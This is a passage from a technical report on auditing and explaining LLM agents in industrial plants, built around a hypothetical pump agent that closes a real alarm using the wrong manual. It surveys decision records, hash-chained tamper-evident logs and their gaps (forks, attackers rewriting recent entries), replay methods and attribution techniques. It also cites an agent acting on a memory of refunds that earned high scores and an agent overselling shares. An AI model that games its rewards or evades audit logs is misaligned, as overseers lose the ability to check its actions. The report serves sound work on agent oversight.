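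Companies that use agents to develop software also rely on human review. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The four companies that had given agents bounded tasks, such as code review or fault analysis, all had a person verify the results, and one company under safety regulation required two evaluators for code review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners in 26 mostly non-industrial domains, found that human evaluation was the main check on deployed agents, with 74% relying on it. Human review gets harder as agents produce more. An operator in the middle of an alarm flood cannot read a full trace for every alarm an agent closes, so the record has to make the doubtful ones easy to find.

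One company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues had built an experimental group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. Certification for safety-related use required documented limits on the system's behaviour, which the company could not provide because the output varied from run to run. A participant said that people in safety-related fields need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they use it every day. Explanations of individual actions would not give them this general knowledge of the tool.

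Another company needed its suppliers to keep old model versions available so that it could reproduce earlier results. Similarly, if a plant's vendor had retired the pump agent's model, an investigator could not run it again.

Practitioners disagree about whether certification requires explanations. Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) draws on interviews with 36 experts and decision-makers, 21 of them from Siemens. Some favoured black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, while many others thought explanations would help certifiers understand a model. The International Society of Automation, which writes many of the standards that plants use, says in *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* (2025) that AI has "no well-established assurance regime". Without one, the dispute is hard to settle.

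An energy engineer told Shah and colleagues that the team never showed AI-generated designs to external stakeholders because it could not explain them. In *Manufacturing insights* (2026), a survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, 12% of manufacturers were confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance, compared with 22% across all industries. Only 7% of the manufacturers had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident.

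### What people on the plant floor want

*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg et al., 2025) reports interviews with five control-room operators at a paper mill, a first step in designing an AI system that forecasts pulp quality. The forecast matters because an operator's adjustment can take hours to show its effect. The operators wanted brief, direct and honest answers that they could act on. One suggested that the system should ask a question back or propose something else to do, as a colleague might.

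Common explanation methods do not give operators this. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), data scientists can interpret the results of SHAP, one of the methods named in the draft Annex 22, but floor operators can rarely act on them. The survey describes a system that found maximum heart rate to be one of the main predictors of workers' fatigue. Its dashboard displays a fatigue score but does not turn it into an instruction for a particular workstation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which deals with nuclear sites, warns that too much detail could delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment.

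Engineers who look after the equipment want help diagnosing problems. In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four process engineers at the chipmaker Infineon about AI that predicts product quality from sensor data. The engineers wanted to know why something had gone wrong and "where to look for errors". One would first run the AI alongside the existing procedures and compare the results. Siemens found that service technicians wanted to know how certain the AI was and the reasons for an alarm, though only two of the 36 interviewees were service technicians. Samples this small can show that a need exists, but not how common it is.

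Executives prioritize controls and records. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, in companies generally rather than in plants. Of these, 80.2% rated safeguards that automatically block an agent when it breaks policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave the same rating to audit trails of an agent's logic and sources. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, so the figures do not show which they would pay for first. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

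Elsayed and Jones also interviewed ten governance practitioners and domain experts. One insisted that a person validate any change an agent makes to machinery settings. Others wanted to know what permissions an agent had when it made a decision. The interviewees often preferred "decision traces" to logs. These traces combine recorded tool calls with the model's own written account of its reasoning.

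### The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto

The fullest list of industry requirements comes from van Schalkwyk and Whiteley (2026), in *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto*. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry association for companies that build or use live software models of equipment, published it in February 2026 as a technical brief. It has no legal force, and the opinions in it are the authors' and not necessarily the Consortium's. The Consortium hopes to turn it into formal standards. Its ten "laws" are, in brief:

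1. The same plant state must always lead to the same validated action.
2. Agents must respect physical limits and models of the process.
3. Explicit rules must set the bounds within which the AI model works.
4. Agents may plan and request actions, but a separate layer must check and execute them.
5. People must be able to override an agent at once, and control must fall back in stages to simpler methods.
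6. Agents must reach plant equipment through a model of the plant, never directly.
7. Every action must be transparent, traceable and explainable.
8. Autonomy must match people's roles, the approvals in place and the risk to safety.
9. Where agents' aims conflict, safety must come first.
10. Agents may learn from experience, but changes must pass validation and formal approval before use.

Law 7, which covers explanations for regulators, operators and other stakeholders, requires complete audit trails of "not just what agents did but why", reasoning that people can understand, and real-time compliance checks. It also requires a mathematical path from sensor data to action through "utility functions", which are formulas that score the options. An LLM agent that simply writes out its next step has no such formula, so this requirement would exclude many current designs or force their makers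 to add one.

The law divides oversight into three parts: people can see what the agent did, understand its reasoning, and change or halt its operation. To conform, a supplier must document decisions for regulators, make root causes traceable through causal models, verify agents' identities cryptographically and link each identity to its actions and their outcomes. Law 7 also names four audit artefacts, applied here to the pump:

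| Artefact | Required content | In the pump run |
|---|---|---|
| Incident replay package | The complete state, so that investigators can reconstruct the agent's decisions exactly | The alarm, the 5.0 mm/s reading, the manual's text, the flow setpoint |
| Decision record schema | Inputs, reasoning, alternatives considered, action taken | 5.0 against 7.1; the option of leaving the alarm open; the closure |
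| Rule-set versioning | The agent's constraints, with a history of changes | The permitted flow range at 09:14 and any earlier changes to it |
| NIST alignment | A mapping to the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute | How the plant's records fit that framework |

The AI Act's rule on logs does not require a record of an agent's reasoning or the alternatives it rejected. In the Consortium's announcement, *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley propose a practical test of auditability. A company should be able to immediately list every decision in which a given constraint was active, with the alternatives the agent considered and the reason for its choice. The company fails the test if staff have to search the logs of 50 agents for this information.

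Two of the manifesto's promises go further than its design supports. The replay package is supposed to allow exact reconstruction of decisions, but Law 1 requires only the checking and execution of actions to be repeatable, so the LLM may reason differently each time. Investigators could restore the plant's state at 09:14 and confirm that the rules would again allow a flow of 95%, yet the model might not propose 95% again. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley also argue that auditability follows naturally once decisions pass through explicit rules. But a rule that permits any flow between 60% and 100% explains only why the system accepted 95%, not why the agent proposed it.

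Van Schalkwyk works for XMPro, a company that builds and deploys industrial multi-agent systems. XMPro has reason to favour requirements that its own products can meet, though that doesn't make the requirements wrong. The manifesto is useful as a contract checklist because it lists the evidence buyers should request, but it reports no tests of its own, so it doesn't show whether plants that follow the ten laws find faults faster or have fewer accidents.

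### Four people and four questions

The requests differ mainly because people ask different questions about the same failure. In the pump run, the approved flow range is again 60% to 100%.

| Person | Question | Answer for the pump | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What do I do now? | Before the trip: return the flow to 80%, reopen the alarm and have someone measure the vibration by hand. After it: keep the pump off until someone has inspected it | A short warning that does not depend on the agent's verdict |
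| Maintenance engineer | Which part is at fault? | The vibration sensor is frozen, and the document library supplied the wrong manual. The pump itself may be damaged | The sensor's history, the installed pump's model number, the manual's edition |
| Investigator | What caused it, and would it recur? | The wrong manual was enough to cause the wrong verdict, and could do so again on any pump of this model. The cause of the trip is unconfirmed | The full trace, the exact model inputs, the protection system's record, repeat runs |
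| Auditor | Was it within approved limits? | Yes: the approved version set a permitted flow | The agent and rule versions in force, its permissions, proof that nobody has altered the log |

No single record is enough to answer all four questions. The operator has only 40 minutes and may be handling other alarms, so a full trace would take too long to read. The agent's summary would be worse, because it would show the vibration as within limits. The warning has to come from another source, such as a second sensor or a check that detects when a reading stops varying.

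The maintenance engineer needs facts that the agent never had. The data historian would show that the reading of 5.0 had repeated for hours, and the plant's equipment register would show which pump is installed.

The investigator and the auditor could reach opposite verdicts from the same entries, because a run can stay within its approved limits and still contain an error that will recur as long as the library holds the old manual. The form of the record also matters, because the formality regulators and auditors need can conflict with the simplicity end users want, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out.

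A plant could keep all the data in one store and give each person a different view of it. This would help, provided the store also included the historian, the equipment register and the protection system's records. But a view can only show what is in the store, so the plant would still need another way to determine what the operator should do next and whether the failure would recur.

The plant also should not tie each view to a job title. Interview research cited in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) found that people take on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. For example, *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) describes how managers of large buildings have to override an AI system when necessary and later explain its failures to tenants or regulators. At a small waterworks at night, the operator who restores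 the flow may also be the first to look for the cause.

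## The case for complete records and replay

Many engineers who build tools for investigating agents believe that diagnosis needs a complete record of each run, protected against later changes. Their main argument is that people can check the facts in such a record. An investigator can compare the reading the pump agent received with the sensor's own history, but cannot look up whether the agent's stated reason was the real one.

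*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents and lists four questions that follow every incident: what exactly the agent did, whether the record can be trusted, whether the run can be inspected or reproduced later, and what changed and what the change affected. Ordinary logs and traces are a poor basis for answering these questions because they are partial, they cannot be re-executed, and people can alter them, which the paper argues disqualifies them as evidence.

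The usual model is the flight recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes the recorder's credibility to the fact that the operator neither builds and seals it nor controls who opens it. A company's record of its own agent is more like a logbook written by the crew, since even tamper-evident entries depend on the company's own software. In the pump run, the protection system is the closest equivalent to a flight recorder, because it logged the trip at 09:54 and the agent could not write to it.

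*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) goes furthest in preferring facts. Its recorder stores the action a model proposed but deliberately omits the model's reasoning. The paper argues that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns. Providers' contracts may also forbid customers from logging it.

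### What to record at each step

The recorder keeps eight fields for each action. The right-hand column shows their values for the last step of the pump run, when the agent raised the flow. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

| Field | Content | In the pump run |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Set the flow to 95% |
| Policy evaluation | The checks on the action, their verdicts and versions | Range of 60–100%: allowed |
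| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what request they saw | None |
| Execution | The exact command sent | Write 95% to the flow setpoint, 09:14 |
| Effects | The result, change or error | Setpoint accepted |
| Context provenance | The sources used, with their hashes | Vibration reading, manual for the older pump |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's and tools' software | The versions running that morning |
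| Delegation provenance | Which agent requested the action, and with what authority | None; the agent worked alone |

These fields would let an auditor check the agent's permissions and see that nobody approved the change. An investigator who wants to repeat the run also needs the exact text the model received. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calls this the model context. Software assembles it for each call from material such as instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, tool results and a list of available tools. If any of these has changed, the investigator is not repeating the same call.

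The plant therefore has to keep the documents themselves. A hash of the manual can confirm which file the agent used, but nobody can recover the 7.1 mm/s limit from the hash. Each sensor value needs one timestamp for when the agent read it and another for when it last changed. In the pump run, these would have been hours apart, which would have exposed the frozen sensor.

The record should also identify the model version, the prompt version and the settings that the software actually sent. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, an IBM study (Khatchadourian, 2026), the logs gave a temperature of zero for calls to Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent a value for this setting, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. The logs also did not distinguish real decisions from the defaults that the software filled in when it could not find a valid decision in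 a model's answer. Recorded details can therefore be wrong, though here an investigator could discover the mistake by reading the code.

### How identifiers link the steps

An agent's run involves several programs, such as the agent itself, the service that runs the model, the document library and the gateway to the control system. To join their records, the agent's software creates one trace identifier for the whole run. Each span has its own identifier and stores its parent's. Every request to another program carries the trace identifier and the current span's identifier, so the receiving program can record its own span as a child of the current one. If the document library ignores these identifiers, its entries will be missing from the trace, and investigators will have to match them to the run by time.

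The programs also need common names for what they record. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model-call span combines the operation and the requested model. According to the software vendor Greptime (2026), versions 1.38 to 1.41 added details of tool calls, document retrieval, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

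These conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked them "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. Names can change between versions, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) warns that a dashboard filtering by an old name may silently miss data. A plant that keeps traces for years should therefore store the version of the conventions with each trace.

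Suppliers are adopting OpenTelemetry anyway. According to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026), Anthropic began exporting traces of Claude agents in this format in October 2026, as a public beta. Connecting each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of that work and engineers review it.

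When an agent at one company hands work to an agent at another, the agents may not share a trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues link the two agents' logs by storing a hash of the requesting agent's entry in the receiving agent's log.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Hashes can also protect a single log. Let e_t be the entry for step t and H a hash function such as SHA-256. The recorder computes

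h_t = H(h_(t−1), e_t)

so each hash depends on the current entry and on all earlier ones. Even a tiny change in the input produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another input with the same one. Suppose someone changes the vibration reading at step 2 from 5.0 to 4.0. The hash recomputed from the altered entry no longer matches the stored h_2. Replacing h_2 would break the match at h_3, and so on to the end of the log.

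A person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from step 2 onwards, so the plant must keep a recent hash where that person cannot change it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final event because there was no later event to check it against. Grouping every 100 events under a combined hash exposed those changes too. Neither method exposed a fork, which is an alternative history with valid hashes. To catch forks, the recorder published the combined hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events. That step is for companies that do not trust each other's infrastructure. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

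The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Neither figure would matter for a plant agent that spends seconds on each model call.

Tamper evidence protects less than the term "flight recorder" might suggest. It does not cover actions that bypass the recorder, and an attacker who takes over the computer can write false new entries. If the system records one event per second and publishes a combined hash for each batch of 100, that attacker might also alter up to 100 seconds of entries before the system publishes their hash. The frozen reading of 5.0 would also pass every check because nobody altered it.

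### Three grades of replay

Replay means running a recorded episode again, but engineers use the word for three procedures that answer different questions.

| Grade | What runs again | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outputs | The ordinary software around the model | What the agent had received at each step; faults in that software | Whether the model would act the same way again |
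| Model run again | The model, from the recorded starting conditions | How often the failure recurs | Which step caused it |
| One step changed | The run, with one input, action or program altered | Whether the change affects the outcome | Causes that nobody thought to vary |

Replay with recorded outputs returns the stored answer each time the agent would have called the model or a tool, instead of making a new call. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires such a replay to reach the same final state from the same starting state and accepted events, but does not require the LLM to generate the same words.

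In the pump run, investigators could stop before step 4 and read the exact context containing 5.0 and 7.1. If the program that reads the model's answers had turned a proposed flow of 85% into 95%, the replay would reproduce that software fault too, and investigators could catch it. But the replay would also close the alarm every time, even if the model would do so only once in a hundred new runs.

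Measuring how often the model would close the alarm requires calling the model again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that with hosted models, "'Run it again' is a new experiment, not a reproduction." Khatchadourian distinguishes live reruns, in which the agent queries its tools again, from controlled reruns, in which the tools' responses follow a fixed rule. If someone had replaced the sensor since the pump alarm, a live rerun would test a different situation. A controlled rerun needs a rule for requests that are not in the record, since the agent may ask for a different manual this time.

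Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on synthetic financial tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a human, a difference that comparing only the decisions would have hidden.

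Three reruns are also too few to find a rare failure. If a failure recurs in 10% of independent reruns, the chance of missing it in n reruns is 0.9ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must satisfy

1 − 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The investigator therefore needs 29 reruns. Three would reveal the failure only 27% of the time, and finding a failure that recurs in 1% of reruns would take 299. After a repair that only halved the failure rate, from 10% to 5%, 29 reruns would still all succeed 23% of the time.

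To learn what caused a failure, investigators change one step and run the rest again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that can resample a decision, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier context or switch the model. For the pump, investigators could replace the wrong limit of 7.1 with the correct 4.5. If the agent still closed the alarm at a reading of 5.0, the comparison in its explanation probably did not determine the decision. The best argument for complete records is that a good enough record lets investigators test an explanation.

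They must repeat each version many times and compare how often the alarm closes. Shah also warns that redrawing an early decision makes the agent redraw all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's software therefore assigns blame to the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, it divides the blame between them. In an artificial example of this kind, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to a third. These tests used simple simulated runs with known causes, and plant failures may be harder to trace.

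The changed part can also be software. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recorded failures to test repairs. In one incident, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. The test supplied the model's recorded order and ran the trading tool live, with and without a new limit on order size. Across six incidents, the tests rejected the faulty tools and accepted the repaired ones. Replay with only recorded outputs could not distinguish faulty tools from repaired ones, because the tools never ran.

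That result shows that the method works as designed, but not how many real faults it would catch. Chawla and Koul simulated the models and built the incidents, repairs and tests together. They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51. Another 110 made no difference on the one recorded input, so the tests could not detect them with these recordings. For the same reason, a plant would need recordings of many alarms to test a new rule for closing them.

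In a plant, the replay must also run separately from the real equipment. If the agent proposes a flow of 95% again, the command has to go to a simulator, so the result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the pump. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* adds that changing one factor does not by itself prove cause. Investigators still need repeated runs and controls for other differences.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

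An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. At temperatures above zero, the software picks the next token partly by chance. At zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice the output often differs between runs.

The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors (GPUs) may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The pump agent's output could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server at 09:14.

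In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different completions, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. The completions matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to msuiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. Willison (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the main cause is changing server load, which changes the batch size.

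Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the answers diverged at that word. Models that wrote out long reasoning varied much more than those that did not, which matters for agents because each step builds on earlier text.

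Several techniques reduce this variation, but each repairs only part of it.

- **Fixed kernels.** Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. He and colleagues wrote versions that always add in the same order, and all their completions then matched. Matrix multiplication became about 20% slower, and the guarantee holds only for one type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which offers a method that works across types.
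- **Higher precision.** Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the differences. Their method saves memory by storing the model in 16-bit form and computing in 32-bit.
- **Pinned versions.** Fixing the model and prompt versions prevents a silent update from changing the agent, but does not control batches.
- **Durable execution.** Software saves each completed step, so an agent that crashes at step nine resumes there and does not repeat eight steps. Yaron Schneider, co-founder of the software company Diagrid, recommends this in TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures* (2026). It avoids new variation in finished steps, but it would also preserve the pump agent's wrong limit.

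A plant that uses a hosted model usually cannot choose the kernels or control the batches. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still describes the problem as present in production systems. A plant that runs its own model has more control. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, replayed exactly. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a database unchanged, so the plant still needs recorded tool results.

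### Objections and replies

Storage need not rule out complete records. If a plant's agents made 10,000 model calls a day with 50 kilobytes of context each, a year of contexts would take up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Much of that would be repeated text, and the plant could store each manual once and refer to it by its hash. High-frequency sensor data or camera images would need far more space, but the historian may already hold the sensor data.

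Confidentiality is a harder problem. Model contexts can contain process recipes, passwords and staff names, and Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises developers to keep prompts out of traces by default. A trace without prompts is safer to share, but it lacks the text an investigator needs most. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that NovaFabric, by contrast, stores model requests and responses at every recording level, contrary to its design principle, and that its scanner for secrets misses passwords, among other things.

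As a compromise, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key and keep only hashes and basic details in the protected log. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can confirm that the decrypted text matches the log. The protection fails if a court orders the company to hand over the key from which it derived the others. This approach suits a plant better than leaving the text out, provided someone looks after the keys for as long as the plant keeps the records.

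Another difficulty is that providers change and retire models. Replay with recorded outputs still works, since it never calls the model. The other two grades do call it, so a plant that wants them should secure continued access in its contract or use a model whose weights it can store. Some providers also hide their models' reasoning, but this matters little to Bindschaedler and colleagues, who would not record it anyway.

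The most serious objection is that even a complete record can be too hard to search for answers. Supporters reply that good structure makes records searchable. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incident and the queries, so structured records may help real investigators less.

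Software can also suggest where to start looking. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) ranks events, without replaying them, by how much changing each one would probably affect the outcome. In a collection of 163,815 events, its top five suggestions per trace included 93% of the high-effect events in unfamiliar kinds of trace. This narrows the search, though an event with a large effect is not necessarily a fault.

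Neither method would explain why the pump agent raised the flow after closing the alarm. Investigators could test a suspected reason by replaying the run with the alarm left open and counting how often the agent still chose 95%. But they would first have to think of that reason themselves, because none of the eight fields contains one.

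## The case for recording reasons as well as actions

Researchers who want agents to record reasons see the missing reason for the higher flow as a serious gap, because two runs can produce identical logs but have different causes.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives an example from Oracle's cloud business. An agent investigating a database outage checks the listener, the program that accepts connections to the database. In one run, it does so because it plans to test every infrastructure layer in turn. In another, it does so because it noticed "TNS", the prefix of Oracle's network errors, in an error message. Both runs contain the same tool call and result. But an agent following the plan would probably check the listener in any outage, while one relying on the prefix might miss a listener fault that produced a different message.

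The pump agent's last step is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have treated the pump as healthy because it had closed the alarm, in which case the plant could require a new vibration check before any increase in flow. Or it may have been pursuing a production target and would have raised the flow anyway, in which case the plant needs to change how the agent weighs output against the condition of the equipment.

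A log of actions also omits the options an agent rejected. If the agent considered asking someone to measure the vibration by hand and dismissed the idea, its judgement was poor, but if it never thought of the option, the fault may lie in its instructions. Investigators also cannot tell from the log whether the agent gave more weight to the manual than to the history of similar alarms, or whether it believed it had the right manual or never considered the question.

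Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, therefore propose that an agent record the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, its justification for its choice, and the result. They concede that nobody can say in general which facts are relevant or when such a record is complete enough. The idea predates LLM agents. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes an "ethical black box" for robots that would record the internal state of the part that vets a robot's actions. Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, go further and make an agent's ability to state its rationale a prerequisite for deployment.

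Recorded reasons can also expose a fault before anything visibly fails. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks about a delayed shipment and immediately gets a refund. The customer is happy and no error appears, but the agent acted on a memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores. A plant agent that closed alarms because earlier closures had drawn no complaints would look just as reliable until it closed an alarm that signalled a real problem.

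### The questions each method answers

Researchers have several ways to recover or record reasons. The answers below are invented.

| Method | Question | Possible answer for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs influenced the action most? | The manual's limit, then the vibration reading |
| Written reasoning | What reason does the agent give? | "Vibration is below the manual's limit" |
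| Evidence provenance | Where did a fact come from, and how far can the agent rely on it? | The limit of 7.1 mm/s came from a manual for an older pump |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change would have led to a different action? | With a limit of 4.5 mm/s, the alarm would have stayed open |
| Structured decision record | Which options did the agent weigh, and why did it reject the others? | It rejected a measurement by hand as unnecessary |

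Most of these methods began with models that make one prediction from one input, and a long run strains each of them differently.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, the method named in the draft rules for medicines, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. For input i, the value is

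φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, S is any group of inputs that excludes input i, and v(S) is the model's result when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's result when i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding i across all orderings.

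Suppose the pump agent closes the alarm in 10% of runs when it has neither the vibration reading nor the manual, 20% with the reading alone, 30% with the manual alone and 90% with both. The reading adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The manual adds 20 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its value is 45. The two values add up to the full 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

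SHAP suits a controller that computes each action from a fixed set of numbers. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain how a trained controller sets the voltages of two pumps from the water levels in four connected tanks. Even for this controller, the paper adds a forecast of the controller's expected rewards for each action, because a voltage that looks odd now may bring higher rewards later.

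An LLM agent has no fixed set of inputs, since it chooses which tools to call. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) instead scores each tool's contribution by running the agent with different subsets of its tools and comparing each answer with the one it gave when it had them all. Eight tools have 256 subsets, but sampling reduced the number of runs to about 130. On short questions, the scores made sense. Removing the top-ranked tool lowered the answer's similarity to the original by 0.67 on average, while removing the bottom-ranked tool lowered it by 0.05. But the method covers only single exchanges and ignores the order of tool calls. It might rank the document library highly in the pump run without showing how the library's mistake reached the setpoint.

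The model's randomness also means that the scores may no longer add up to the total. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two remedies. Storing one answer for each combination of inputs restores the formula's guarantees but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging many answers gives steadier scores, but they still may not add up to the total.

A long run also tends to contain the same fact in several places. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent, built on a small model, that often tried to use buttons and search boxes that did not exist. When they corrupted the list of available actions, the agent changed its decision only if the list was its sole source for the value it needed. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history. Likewise, if the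 pump agent had copied "limit 7.1" into its notes, deleting the manual afterwards might not change its decision, and the test would wrongly suggest that the manual had no influence.

Aghzal and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. It predicted these invented actions before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adjusting that activity corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of this effect, and the researchers could not trace the error to a few components. A plant might use such a classifier to warn of invented actions, but it would not explain why the agent went wrong.

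Qian and colleagues rebuilt attribution for whole runs. Their software shows the record to the model one piece at a time and measures how much each new piece C_i raises the probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

g_i = log p(a | C₁, …, C_i) − log p(a | C₁, …, C_{i−1})

The method then looks for the decisive sentences within the most influential pieces by deleting each sentence in turn and also testing each one alone. In one case, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

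This fits an agent much better than a ranking of tools does, but Qian and colleagues tested it on only eight runs, which they constructed themselves. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide, and it gives the credit for a combination to whichever piece arrives last. With the invented figures above, counted in percentage points for simplicity, the vibration reading would get 10 points and the manual 70, because the agent read the sensor first.

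### Written reasoning and evidence provenance

Asking the agent to write down its reasons is much simpler. For a single question, a reader can check the reasoning against the answer, but in a run of 40 steps, the reason at step 30 may rest on a mistaken assumption from step 3 that is missing from the text. The pump agent's sentence about the 7.1 mm/s limit had this flaw because it left out which pump the manual was for. Vispute and Kadam add that free text varies in form between models and prompts, which makes it hard to compare across a thousand runs.

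Evidence provenance ties each claim to its source. A citation may be enough for a single answer, but when an agent works over many steps, its software also has to pass along how reliable each source is. Otherwise, later steps treat a doubtful reading from step 2 as fact by step 5.

*Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Truong et al., 2026) builds this into a system that diagnoses faults in bearings and motors from sensor signals. LLM agents decide what to investigate, and fixed software determines how they may use the results. Before running a batch of measurements, an agent must declare which properties of the signal remain unresolved and commit to the whole batch, so it cannot stop at the first favourable result. The software tests each measurement on labelled examples of known faults. If the measurement passes, the software marks its result "corroborative", and the result can support a diagnosis. Otherwise,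 the software marks it "advisory", and it can only guide further investigation. The final record includes these marks and whether the diagnosis met the software's requirements.

The system scored higher overall than the alternatives Nguyen and colleagues tried, including on data from an industrial customer. This is evidence that its diagnoses are better, but it doesn't show that the record helps anyone investigate a wrong one. The distinction would still suit the pump agent, whose software could treat any limit from a manual as advisory until it had matched the manual's model number to the plant's equipment register.

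### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation for a single prediction is easy to produce by changing one input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes. In an agent's run, the change also affects every input the agent receives afterwards. Aghzal and colleagues tried to provoke the web agent's error by removing the valid action it had chosen. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases, and after one step the two runs were too different to compare.

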